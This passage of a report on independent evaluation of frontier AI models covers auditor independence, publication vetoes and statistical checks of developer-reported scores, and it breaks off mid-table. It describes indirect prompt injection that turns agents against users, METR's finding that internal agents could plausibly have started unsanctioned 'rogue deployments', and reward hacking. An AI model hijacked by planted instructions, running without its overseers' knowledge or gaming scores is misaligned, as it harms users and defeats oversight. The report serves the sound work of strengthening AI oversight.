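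Brundage and colleagues think AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, for technical and organisational reasons. To rule out undisclosed training runs, an auditor has to track how the company uses its computing power, which Brundage and colleagues consider technically difficult to do well. AAL-4 would also need hardware that can prove which computations it performed. Environments that protect both sides' secrets are also immature. Anthropic and the UK institute have tried one, but only on small systems outside production.

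On the organisational side, AAL-3 requires several accredited auditors, payment from someone other than the audited company, and an oversight body that can inspect the audit itself. Brundage and colleagues are still urging others to create an accreditation programme and a body to supervise auditors. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon. METR has been present inside Anthropic since October, which provides the continuing contact that AAL-3 requires, but AAL-3 also requires authority to examine anything in the company.

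Cost is a further obstacle. AAL-1 would cost an estimated $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. All of these estimates are very uncertain.

### What accountants may claim

Professional standards specify what accountants may claim after each type of engagement. Two types give no assurance. In a compilation, under the international standard ISRS 4410, the accountant helps a client turn its own figures into financial statements but does not verify the figures. In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, under ISRS 4400, the accountant carries out steps agreed beforehand, such as comparing fifty invoices with the ledger, and reports the results of each, but leaves any overall conclusion to the reader.

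The other two types, limited and reasonable assurance engagements, do give assurance. Brown (2026) explains them in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* using ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance on matters other than historical financial information. In a limited assurance engagement, practitioners report whether anything came to their attention that suggests a material misstatement, which is an error large enough to matter to users. A reasonable assurance engagement requires more evidence because practitioners give a positive opinion.

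| Engagement | The practitioner may state | The practitioner may not state | Nearest case in AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compilation | That the statements present the client's figures | That the figures are correct | An outsider tabulates a developer's scores |
| Agreed-upon procedures | What each agreed step found | An overall conclusion | An outsider reruns ten tests the developer named and reports ten scores |
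| Limited assurance | That nothing suggesting a material misstatement came to light | A positive opinion that the claim is correct | A review that finds no serious fault in a safety claim |
| Reasonable assurance | An opinion on whether the claim meets stated criteria | That the claim is certain | A thorough examination against an agreed threshold |

Agreed-upon procedures in accounting are the most instructive comparison. A replication has much the same form when a developer commissions it and chooses the tests. The evaluator can report that it got the same scores, but has no basis for saying that the model is safe.

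ISAE 3000 also separates the level of assurance from who did the measuring. In an attestation engagement, someone else measures the subject and the practitioner examines the result, which covers review, re-analysis and replication. In a direct engagement, the practitioner does the measuring, as in an own-method test. Either can give limited or reasonable assurance. The standard also distinguishes the roles of the party responsible for the subject, the party that measures it, the party that commissions the work, the practitioner and the intended users. Who commissioned the evaluation is a useful addition to the seven questions, because whoever commissions an evaluation often chooses its question.

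Brown, of the algorithm-auditing firm BABL AI, argues that AI evaluation should adopt this framework instead of inventing another. His evidence also shows the framework's limits. The European Commission used ISAE 3000 as a benchmark for audits of large online platforms and required reasonable assurance. Auditors could handle questions about procedure, such as whether a platform had a process for managing risk. They struggled to assess how the algorithms behaved, because hardly any accepted criteria existed and each firm had to develop its own.

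Most safety claims share a weakness in their criteria. ISAE 3000 requires criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and a threshold that a developer wrote for its own model does not automatically meet that standard. If the developer never set a number that would have changed its decision, as Mowshowitz complained about CB-2, an evaluator has little basis for a positive opinion. The terms that AI evaluation shares with auditing can also mislead. Brundage and colleagues call AAL-1 "limited assurance", but they concede that some standards in other fields would not count such an engagement as an audit.

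### A system-card passage, sentence by sentence

OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* in September 2026 for a predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra. Under the heading "External Evaluations", it has a short passage about Gray Swan and indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI agent reads, such as a web page, to turn the agent against its user. The table paraphrases the passage's five sentences in order.

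| Sentence | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ran robustness evaluations in collaboration with Gray Swan, which develops such tests. | Cannot be classified | "In collaboration" leaves open who did what |
| Gray Swan evaluated how susceptible Astra was in coding, tool use and computer use. | Own-method test, provisionally | It names Gray Swan as the party that evaluated the model, but gives no result |
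| The evaluations test whether hidden instructions can lead an agent into harm, such as data theft. | Not a finding | It describes the purpose of the test |
| On 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's collection, a version of Astra with safeguards on was more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol. | Cannot be classified | The attacks are Gray Swan's, but it names nobody as having run or scored them |
| The estimated attack success rate across 15 attempts per scenario was 8.5%, against 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. | Cannot be classified | It names nobody as having made the estimate |

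Two readings fit the results. If Gray Swan ran and scored the attacks, the 8.5% comes from an own-method test and OpenAI is relaying the result. If OpenAI ran Gray Swan's attacks in-house, the figure is OpenAI's own finding on an outside benchmark, as with Anthropic and ExploitBench. The heading and the second sentence support the first reading, but the opening words support the second. Either company could settle this by stating who ran and scored the attacks, and could also confirm whether the tested version of Astra was the one OpenAI released.

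Who produced each finding matters because OpenAI's internal result looks better than Gray Swan's. Astra resisted OpenAI's own indirect attacks 99.79% of the time, averaged over queries. Those attacks came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also uses to train its models, so the test and the training may miss the same weaknesses. The two figures measure different things, since Gray Swan counts a scenario as lost if any of 15 attempts succeeds. But a 0.21% failure rate applied independently to each of 15 attempts would mean losing only about 3% of scenarios. Gray Swan's attacks seem to have found weaknesses that GPT-Red found less often, as one would hope from a test with different sources of error.

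In the summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic concludes that the model is far from able to replace its researchers and adds that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination". That sentence doesn't identify who did the testing, what method they used or what they found. Anthropic used almost the same words about Claude Mythos 5 in June, but there it named METR, so a reader knows whose report to look for, though not whether METR ran its own tests or examined Anthropic's. METR is also the likely tester of Opus 5.5, since its list of publications includes a pre-release test of that model. But the judgment that the findings were "consistent" is Anthropic's, so a reader who wants METR's conclusion has to look for it in METR's own publications.

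## Checking the evaluator's independence from the developer

An evaluator can design, run and score a test without the developer's help and still need its permission to publish the result. So anyone weighing a finding has to check the evaluator's ties to the developer as well as who did the work. The usual ties are payment, free access and computing credits, the developer's choice of evaluator, staff moving between the two organizations, confidentiality agreements, the developer's approval of publications, and the evaluator's hope of being invited back. None of these proves a result wrong, but any of them could cause an alarming result to be softened, delayed or withheld.

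### Payment, access and credits

An evaluator who depends on a developer's fees has a reason to prefer the milder of two defensible readings. AI tests often allow more than one reading, as the choice of marking rule for GPT-5.6 Sol showed. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recall that the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions from consulting for the energy company Enron while auditing its books, and ignored signs of fraud. They also warn that assessors may recruit from AI companies, and that these recruits may still hold shares they cannot yet sell.

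OpenAI offers all of its outside assessors compensation, as direct payment, credits for using its models, or both, though some decline it. OpenAI promises that no payment depends on a test's results, but an assessor who wants another contract still has a reason to please the company.

METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations and risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It relies on donations, including some from the UK's AI Security Institute, and refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. METR's *Updates*, a list of its posts, reports that it raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it has little need for developers' fees.

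METR depends on developers for access to their models. It accepts access and tokens from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and uses them for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Only the developer can provide access to an unreleased model, so it can reward or punish even an evaluator who takes no money by granting or withholding that access. A developer can also weaken a test directly by limiting the evaluator to a small token budget or a few days' access, which tends to produce the low scores that support a safety claim.

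Funding pages show some of an evaluator's financial ties. Epoch AI's *Funders*, for example, gives the date and amount of every donation of $70,000 or more to the research non-profit. A list of donations won't normally include free credits or the shares that individual staff hold, so a reader has to ask about these separately. It also helps to know what share of the evaluator's income comes from the developer, since a small evaluator may depend on a fee that would be trivial to a large one.

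### Who picks the evaluator, and where its staff come from

A developer that picks its own evaluator can pick a lenient one, or an honest one whose methods seldom find the danger in question. In the second case, the developer can get a favorable result without anyone distorting the findings. A developer can also deny an evaluator access, as Anthropic did when it withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from the UK institute before release.

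METR labels its published model evaluations either "Partnership" or "No company involvement". Of the 15 listed, 12 are partnerships, all on models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three cover models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. METR needed no invitation to evaluate these, but it had no inside information and could only test what the public could use. The label shows whether the developer took part, but not on what terms. It is harder to find out whether the developer first approached another evaluator, and usually only the developer or the rejected evaluator can say.

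Staff moves from developers to evaluators are easier to trace. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that Beth Barnes, who founded METR, had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. OpenAI alumni founded AVERI, the auditing institute where Miles Brundage works, according to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*. Such people know how developers build and test models, which few outsiders do. They may also be biased toward the company by friendships or shares, or against it by a grievance.

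Moves from evaluator to developer are also a problem, because an evaluator who hopes for a job at a developer has a reason not to embarrass it. Public career histories show where people used to work, but for an older evaluation it is also worth checking where its authors work now.

### Confidentiality agreements and publication approval

OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements with outside testers. It calls them illustrative, and they seem to come from more than one contract, so any given evaluator may not have agreed to all of them. Under one excerpt, the evaluator may use its work for non-commercial research and publication only if OpenAI approves the text in writing beforehand.

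The agreement's definition of OpenAI's confidential information covers unreleased models, their outputs, and whatever the evaluator creates or discovers by using them, including the evaluator's own findings. The terms of the agreement are also confidential, so an evaluator bound by this clause can't simply tell readers what it signed.

Another, milder excerpt lifts the restrictions after two years, except for trade secrets, and exempts non-commercial publications on results from versions that OpenAI has released publicly. An evaluator blocked from publishing a test result under this clause could repeat the test on the released model and publish that result, but only after OpenAI had decided to release the model. Some findings could never be published this way, because testers sometimes use versions without safeguards, which OpenAI doesn't release.

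An appendix to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) describes Anthropic's terms. The review examined Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by acting against its developer's intentions. Because the two organisations had a mutual non-disclosure agreement, Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication, mainly to remove sensitive information, and METR could indicate any redaction. Anthropic could also veto the whole review, which METR attributes to the process still being a pilot. In the end, METR rephrased one minor criticism to reveal less about how training had changed since Opus 4.5.

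Anthropic also let METR say publicly throughout the review that it was under way. This concession was valuable because outsiders would have known to ask why if the review had never been published.

A veto does most harm when readers don't know how many evaluations took place. The independent test in the earlier worked example gives a pass with probability 0.95 if the safety claim is true and 0.30 if it is false. If a developer commissions one such test and would have blocked a bad result, a published pass still has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.30 = 3.17, so the veto doesn't weaken the evidence.

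Suppose the developer secretly commissions three such tests, with independent errors, and publishes only one pass. If the claim is true, at least one pass is almost certain. If the claim is false, the probability of at least one pass is 1 − 0.70³ = 0.66. The likelihood ratio falls to about 1.5, and the published pass raises the probability that the claim is true from 0.88 to 0.92 instead of 0.96. The numbers are illustrative, but the effect is a reason to ask a developer how many outside evaluations it commissioned as well as what the published ones found.

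Private correspondence with a developer can change a review well before the question of a veto arises. METR sent Anthropic a draft on 25 February 2026, and Anthropic revised its own report by 3 March. METR then removed two significant criticisms and six minor ones from its review, but it kept the first version and listed what it had removed. Readers can therefore see which criticisms METR dropped, but when private correspondence settled them, readers often have to trust that Anthropic's answer was good.

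### The hope of another invitation

Contracts don't record an evaluator's wish to be asked back, so the best evidence of it is the history of the evaluator's relationship with the developer. METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. In the third review, published in May 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic's section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR published two more reviews that autumn, and its staff began working inside the company.

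So at least one harsh verdict did not end METR's relationship with the developer. This counts in favour of both organisations, but METR is unusually prominent, so dropping it would attract attention. A small firm that delivered the same verdict might never hear from the developer again, and outsiders would have no way to notice.

### The Frontier Risk Report as an engagement

The fullest account of how these pressures work is by METR, an evaluator, in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. The report was a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents developers use internally might act against the developers' intentions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and the assessment covered 16 February to 16 March.

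Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Each also supplied non-public information about what those models could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast it was progressing. METR combined this with its own tests and public sources. It assessed the companies rather than a particular model and designed the assessment to be repeated periodically, so the work did not have to fit a launch date.

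METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. A week before publication, METR sent the companies a draft to notify them, and it made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. The agreements gave no company the right to approve the public text, so none could block METR's conclusion that internal agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission) but could not have made them highly robust.

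The companies had other ways to influence the report. Before approving the use of its non-public information, any company could leave without METR disclosing it, so readers cannot tell whether METR began with four companies or more. A company with alarming internal evidence would have the strongest reason to leave, so the companies that stayed may look better than the industry as a whole.

Companies could also redact or anonymise information about themselves. METR mentioned redactions only where it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it admits was a subjective judgment. Some interesting details that supported its main claims were removed without any note.

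METR acknowledges that its need for good working relationships with the companies affected the design, including the silent exit, and smaller decisions, such as how readily it contested redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim because the claim was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its core assessment. Leaving out a claim one can't defend is good practice, but readers cannot know whether METR would have been as strict with a flattering one. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, although a customer or regulator might want such comparisons.

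METR stands by its conclusions and thinks future assessments need clearer standards for what companies must disclose. A reader who commented on the report thought that METR needs the relationship more than the companies need the evaluation. The terms support this view, since any company could have withdrawn without public consequences, while METR could not do the assessment without the companies. Still, the pilot improved on engagements in which METR had to submit reports for approval, and METR deserves credit for publishing the weaknesses that others now cite against it.

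### What publication review protects and what it can hide

There are good reasons to let a developer see a report before publication. An evaluator who has worked with unreleased models may know trade secrets or details that would help an attacker, and developers would share less of this material if they could not protect it. Developers can also catch factual errors that an outsider might easily miss, such as a wrong model version. OpenAI gives confidentiality and factual accuracy as its reasons for reviewing publications. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured chance to correct facts, provided it gives them no undue influence on conclusions.

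Outsiders who have seen redacted material have sometimes agreed with the redactions. Anthropic removed five passages from the public version of its report on Opus 4.6. METR read all five and thought that publishing any of them would have had some downside for Anthropic without much improving the public's understanding of the risk. However, it believed Anthropic could safely have published some information from one passage.

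These reasons justify advance notice and limited redaction, but not a general veto, which METR wants removed from its reviews. The Frontier Risk Report shows that an evaluator can protect confidential information without giving up control of the final text.

METR has often stated that redactions did not alter its conclusions. After its evaluation of GPT-5, METR's Lucas Sato wrote that METR had removed details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report. He said none of this affected the conclusions. METR also described the information missing from its Opus 4.6 review as "not load-bearing" for any major conclusion. Such statements are useful, especially when they list what is missing, because the developer's staff know whether they are true and METR would be badly hurt if one of them exposed a false statement.

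But a reader who can't see the missing text has to take METR's word for it. The statements also cover only text removed during the review, and an evaluator who expects a review may never write anything the developer would object to. Redaction can remove the evidence needed to check a conclusion while leaving the conclusion in place.

That last problem arose in November 2026, when METR reported on the speed of Anthropic's research after about 11 weeks with the company's internal data. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' capabilities roughly twice as fast as a year earlier. This time METR did not call the redactions unimportant. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quotes METR's admission that the redactions covered some of the key findings behind its conclusions about risk. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development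 amid CEO's call to slowdown* that the redactions also limited how METR could present its more detailed estimates.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). "We redacted a lot," he wrote, and he accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risk that worried METR. He also said that METR had complete independence in forming its conclusions.

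Both of McCandlish's points may be right. METR could have reached its conclusions freely even though readers could not review its reasoning. The finding could also have helped Anthropic, which was planning to sell shares to the public that month. News of accelerating research could attract investors as well as alarm regulators, so we can't assume the finding is credible just because it seemed unwelcome to the company.

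### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

Nobody has measured how much such ties bias AI evaluations, but economists have measured the bias in pollution audits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India. Industrial plants there with high pollution potential must submit a yearly audit by a firm they hire and pay.

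Under the old system's formal safeguards, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and risked losing their certification over inaccurate reports. But plants in the control group paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

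The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and chose about half of the plants at random for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, typically ten days later.
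- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of these false readings were just below it, where they would attract little attention. The new system reduced such false reports by 23 percentage points, or 80%. The plants then cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the control group. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

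Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. Duflo and colleagues compared the same auditors' work under each system and still found the improvement, so it did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. A firm's reputation for integrity is therefore not enough to resolve concerns about who hires and pays it.

The experiment tested all the changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Without random assignment, an auditor could still win clients by being lenient, even if somebody checked a sample of the readings. Without the checks, a plant could bribe an auditor whatever the official fee was. Without an adequate fee, even a randomly assigned auditor could not afford to do the work.

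### What carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors. The incentive they studied clearly exists in AI, where the developer also chooses the evaluator and may pay it. But each part of the reform would face a different obstacle.

| Part of the Gujarat reform | Possible equivalent in AI | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | An outside body picks the evaluator | Few evaluators are qualified, and a developer can refuse access |
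| Flat fee from a central pool | A common fund pays for staff and computing | Money does not buy access to an unreleased model |
| Repeated measurements | A second team rescores transcripts or reruns a sample of tests | The second team needs the same access and records |
| Pay for accuracy | A bonus for results that the second team confirms | It rewards errors that both teams share |

The largest difference is in the measurement. Two technicians following an accepted procedure to sample the same chimney should get similar readings, but two competent evaluators may disagree about a model because one built a better harness. Paying them to agree could discourage the one who tried harder. Repeated checks would work best on the parts of an evaluation with a definite answer, such as whether the transcripts support the published score.

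The market for AI evaluation is also much smaller. In the experiment's first year, 42 audit firms worked on the plants in the sample. Far fewer organisations can test the most advanced AI models, and Barnes has said that METR struggles to hire enough researchers. Choosing an evaluator at random from three candidates would still stop a developer from picking the most lenient one, but it would not put as much distance between evaluator and developer as a large pool could.

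A plant in Gujarat that failed to submit an audit risked losing its water and electricity. When an evaluator depends on a developer's invitation, the developer faces no comparable penalty for refusing an evaluation.

### Weighing the remedies

Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies pay into a common fund, run by an independent non-profit, that would select and pay the assessors. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its investment in developing general-purpose AI, which would have been about $10 million to $50 million for a leading company in 2025. The first money would come through the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are the companies under assessment, so the fund's independence would depend largely on whether they could later reduce their payments or influence appointments.

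A fund would keep an evaluator's income from depending on any one developer, but its power to select evaluators would matter more than its money. METR accepts no fees, so a new source of payment would change little for it. A fund also could not make a developer provide access, and an evaluator it sent might still have to sign the developer's confidentiality agreement.

If a body outside the industry assigned evaluators, developers could not choose their own, and evaluators would have less reason to seek another invitation. This looks like the strongest remedy, but it requires a law or a binding promise that developers will admit whichever evaluator is assigned. Brundage and colleagues propose the more modest remedy of standard terms of engagement, which would make it harder for a company to shop for a favourable auditor.

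Koivula and Tlaie also want assessors who work with a single company to rotate after a set period. False reports remained common under Gujarat's old system even though auditors had to leave a plant after three years, and the plant chose each replacement. Rotation has a drawback in AI because an evaluator may spend months building a test and learning how a developer works, so it makes little sense unless someone other than the developer picks the successor.

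Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods before people move from a developer to auditing or the reverse. A long ban would exclude many of the people who understand these systems best. A narrower rule would bar people from evaluating a former employer while they hold its shares, and from judging work they did there themselves. This would address the most serious conflicts of interest and shrink the workforce less.

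Brundage and colleagues also call for mandatory disclosure of financial relationships. Disclosure takes little effort and helps readers decide how far to trust a result, but it doesn't remove the financial relationship or show how much to discount the result. It also can't work while contracts require their own terms to be kept confidential. Professional discipline could help, because evaluators who already have something to lose by offending a developer would also have something to lose by pleasing one. Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* recommends published ethical standards, public registers, complaints procedures and, in serious cases, removal from the register.

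Evaluators have begun to set terms together. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations, planned to launch publicly at an event in San Diego and release a new standard for independent evaluations there, according to the invitation to Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*. A common standard could help evaluators most in negotiations, because a developer would find it harder to reject an evaluator over its terms if competing evaluators demanded the same ones. A report that cites the forum's standard, AEF-1, should still state the actual terms of the engagement.

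An evaluator negotiating today is unlikely to get random assignment or central payment. Four companies have already accepted a public report that they may check for errors but not block, so an evaluator can reasonably ask for the same. It should also ask to announce the engagement at the start, so that the company can't withdraw unnoticed.

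## Verifying a result the developer produced

An evaluator with the right to publish still needs a conclusion worth publishing. Suppose a developer gives its model one attempt at each of 200 cyber tasks and reports that the model solved 40 of them, or 20%. The developer's danger threshold is 25%, so it claims that the model lacks the capability and asks an outside evaluator to vouch for the 20% figure.

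The evaluator should establish exactly what the developer claims, confirm that the developer tested the right model, obtain every run, recompute the score, re-grade a sample of transcripts, re-run the tests that determine whether the claim holds, and record what nobody checked. The evaluator should follow this order, because recomputing the score is useless if the developer handed over the wrong runs.

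### Why the developer's answer is the weakest evidence

The quickest check is to ask the developer whether the figure is right. Financial auditors may likewise question company staff, a procedure known as inquiry. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US-listed companies, sets detailed rules on such evidence in *AS 1105*. Under that standard, inquiry alone is not enough to support a conclusion.

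The standard also generally treats evidence as more reliable when it comes from a knowledgeable source outside the company, when the auditor obtains it directly, and when it is an original document rather than a copy. An answer from the developer's staff is indirect evidence from inside the company, and it is usually based on a summary rather than the original records. Asking staff also won't reveal an honest mistake about a score, because they will give the same answer as if they were right.

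A developer may say that an internal team has already reviewed the result. The Center for Audit Quality (2019), an association of US audit firms, warned its members about the same claim in audits of company accounts. A sign-off is little or no evidence that the review worked, so the auditor has to examine how the reviewer found and investigated discrepancies. For an AI test, the evaluator would ask which transcripts the internal team read, what it questioned and what it changed as a result.

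The other procedures in the standard all have equivalents in AI evaluation:

| Procedure | What an AI evaluator would do | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Ask the developer's staff how they ran the test | Anything the staff don't know or won't tell |
| Inspection | Read the transcripts, settings and logs | Records that are missing or false |
| Observation | Watch the staff run the test | What they do when nobody is watching |
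| Confirmation | Get a written answer straight from a third party, such as the contractor who graded the attempts | Errors the third party made |
| Recalculation | Work out the score again from the individual marks | Wrong marks |
| Reperformance | Run the test again independently | Flaws in the test itself |
| Analytical procedures | Compare the score with the model's other scores and its predecessor's | Errors that leave the score plausible |

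Inquiry is still useful for deciding where to look. Asking may be the only way an evaluator learns that the developer replaced the grader halfway through, and the evaluator can then inspect the marks from before and after the change. But the board warns that more evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality, so even after ten consistent answers from one team, an evaluator still needs to check the logs.

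### The claim, the model and the runs

The evaluator should first write the claim down specifically enough that a result could contradict it. "The model scored 20%" is too vague until the evaluator knows the number of attempts, the token budget, the tools, whether safeguards were on, and how the grader treated crashes and shortcuts. The number of attempts alone can change a score substantially. A model that solves a task in one of every twenty attempts on average has about a 40% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts.

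It also helps to separate the figure from the conclusion the developer draws from it. A recount can test whether the model solved 40 of these tasks at one attempt each, but not whether the model would be useless to an attacker, because that depends on how well the tasks represent real attacks. This step has failed if the evaluator cannot name a result that would prove the claim wrong, or if the developer changes a definition after an unwelcome result.

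Next, the evaluator must confirm that the developer tested the model the claim covers. The test records should contain an exact version identifier, ideally a digital fingerprint of the model file, which the evaluator should compare with the identifier of the model due for release. The evaluator should also compare the system prompts, safeguards and reasoning settings. An evaluator with access to both versions can also send them a fixed set of prompts and compare the answers, then repeat this on the public model after release.

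A mismatch between the tested model and the released one often looks innocent. The test log may date from before training ended, or one results file may contain two version names. The developer may call an earlier snapshot "representative" without scores to support this. In the invented case, an evaluator who verifies a 20% score on a snapshot from three weeks before release can vouch only for that snapshot's score.

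The evaluator then needs the records of every run. The PCAOB requires auditors who rely on a company's own information to test whether it is complete as well as accurate. For an AI test, this means getting a list of all the runs the developer started, including any it stopped or discarded, and checking the list against a record the testing team didn't compile, such as computing logs or bills. Warning signs include gaps in the run numbers and fewer transcripts than attempts.

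A selection of runs can mislead even if every run in it is genuine. Suppose the invented model is exactly at the threshold, with a 25% chance of solving each of the 200 tasks. In a single run, it has about a 6% chance of solving 40 or fewer (20%). If the developer runs the test five times and shows only the lowest score, the chance of a score that low rises to about 26%. A server failure is a good reason to discard a run, provided the developer discards all such runs regardless of their scores.

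### Recounting the score and re-grading transcripts

Once the evaluator has all the runs, it recomputes the score from the individual marks. The arithmetic is easy, but developers can choose which attempts to count. In the invented example, the developer reports a score of 20% because the model solved 40 of 200 attempts. If 40 of the 160 failures were crashes that happened before the model could start work, the developer should have left them out. The model would then have solved 40 of 160 valid attempts, or 25%, which is exactly the threshold.

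Reported results can also contain simple mistakes. In *OEM vs. aftermarket parts and Honda Fit crash tests* (2018), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US non-profit that rates cars, examined crash tests that a law firm had commissioned from a contract laboratory. The laboratory's reports stated that a door opening in one car had shortened by 12 cm. When IIHS asked about this, the laboratory's engineers confirmed that it was an error, but IIHS got the correct figure, 1 cm, by measuring the photographs itself.

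Recalculation cannot find a wrong mark. If the grader marked a successful attack as a failure, the marks will still add up to the published total. The evaluator therefore has to mark some transcripts afresh, without seeing the original marks. For a claim that a model scored low, the errors to worry about are successes marked as failures, so the sample should come mainly from the failures. (Reward hacking causes the opposite error, a score that is too high.)

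Suppose the evaluator re-grades 60 of the 160 failures and finds no mistakes. If a proportion p of the marks are wrong, the chance that 60 random transcripts contain no wrong mark is (1 − p)⁶⁰. This chance falls to 5% when:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) = 0.049

The evaluator can therefore state with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 5%. For a sample with no errors, this bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of transcripts, so lowering it to 1% takes about 300 transcripts. Small samples are almost useless. If 5% of the marks are wrong, a sample of ten has a 60% chance of containing none of them.

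Whether 5% is good enough depends on how far the score is from the threshold. An error rate of 4.9% among 160 failures means about 8 hidden successes. These would raise the score from 40 to 48 out of 200, or 24%, which is still below the threshold, so a clean sample of 60 is enough in this case. If the sample contained a single mistake, the bound would rise to 7.7%, or about 12 hidden successes, and the score could be as high as 26%. The evaluator should then re-grade all 160. (The formula assumes a very large pool of transcripts, so it is slightly too cautious for a pool of 160.)

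The calculation also assumes random sampling, in which every transcript in the pool has the same chance of selection. The evaluator has to draw the sample from a complete list after the developer has handed over the transcripts. If the developer picks the 60, or the evaluator takes the first 60 in the folder, a clean result puts no bound on the error rate of the rest.

Auditors may also select items that look suspicious or have a history of error, but under the PCAOB standard they cannot project the results to the remaining items. An evaluator likewise has good reason to read the failures in which the model came closest to success, but has to keep them separate from the random sample of 60.

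The person re-grading must also be able to recognise a mistake. If a re-grader who knows little about cyberattacks spots only half of the wrong marks, finding none in a sample of 60 gives an upper bound on the error rate of nearly 10% instead of 5%. Two specialists who mark the same transcripts separately can give some idea of how many mistakes either would miss.

### Choosing which tests to run again

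Reading the records won't show what the model would do in a second run. The Frontier Model Forum says assessors may re-run a whole set of evaluations when risks are high and resources permit, but more commonly concentrate on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a decision threshold. If the threshold is 25%, a score of 20% is close enough to qualify, while a score of 2% would be a lower priority because the second score would have to be far higher to change the decision.

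According to the Forum, replication often reveals mistakes in how the developer ran the original test, biases in the scoring, or the model's sensitivity to small changes in the prompt. Settings such as temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's answers, can also affect the result in ways that nobody noticed the first time.

However, evaluators who follow the Forum's advice would skip an unsurprising low score, even if a broken harness had produced it. A developer that knows the rule can also predict which of its results evaluators won't re-run. Evaluators should therefore also re-run a few tests chosen at random, as the engineering colleges in Gujarat did when they repeated a random fifth of the auditors' pollution readings.

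Besides the need for a nearly identical model and complete records, down to the exact prompts and scoring rubrics, the Forum names three obstacles to replication:

- Re-running large tests takes a lot of time and computing power.
- The test may depend on company secrets, or on infrastructure that the developer cannot safely share.
- Advanced models are nondeterministic, so the same prompt can produce a different answer each time.

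Some of these problems have partial solutions. If the infrastructure is secret, the evaluator can run the test on the developer's premises. Watching the developer's staff run it is a poorer substitute, because the evaluator sees only what happens while present, and staff may behave differently when watched. If computing is expensive, the evaluator can re-run a random subset of the tasks, though the result will be less precise. Several runs in each set-up will show how much of a difference in results is normal variation.

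Missing documentation is harder to work around. If the evaluator can't reconstruct the test from the developer's records, the developer probably can't either, which is itself a finding. An evaluator who guesses at the missing details is running a slightly different test, so a different score won't show that the original was wrong.

The first re-run should copy the developer's method as closely as possible. An evaluator who improves the harness at the same time won't know whether a higher score comes from the improvement or from an error in the original run.

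### When the second run disagrees with the first

Suppose the evaluator in the invented case re-runs all 200 tasks and the model solves 56, or 28%. This result is above the 25% threshold, while the developer's was below it. Could the difference be due to chance?

One way to find out is to treat the runs as separate samples of 200. Together the two runs solved 96 out of 400 tasks, or 24%. The standard error of the difference between two such samples is:

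√(0.24 × 0.76 × (1/200 + 1/200)) = 0.043

The actual difference is 0.08, so z = 0.08 / 0.0427 = 1.87. This is below 1.96, the usual threshold for statistical significance. On this test the gap could be due to chance, and a developer might reasonably say that the two results are consistent.

But both runs used the same 200 tasks, so the evaluator can compare them task by task:

| | Solved in the re-run | Not solved in the re-run | Total |
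|---|---|---|---|
| Solved in the developer's run | 30 | 10 | 40 |
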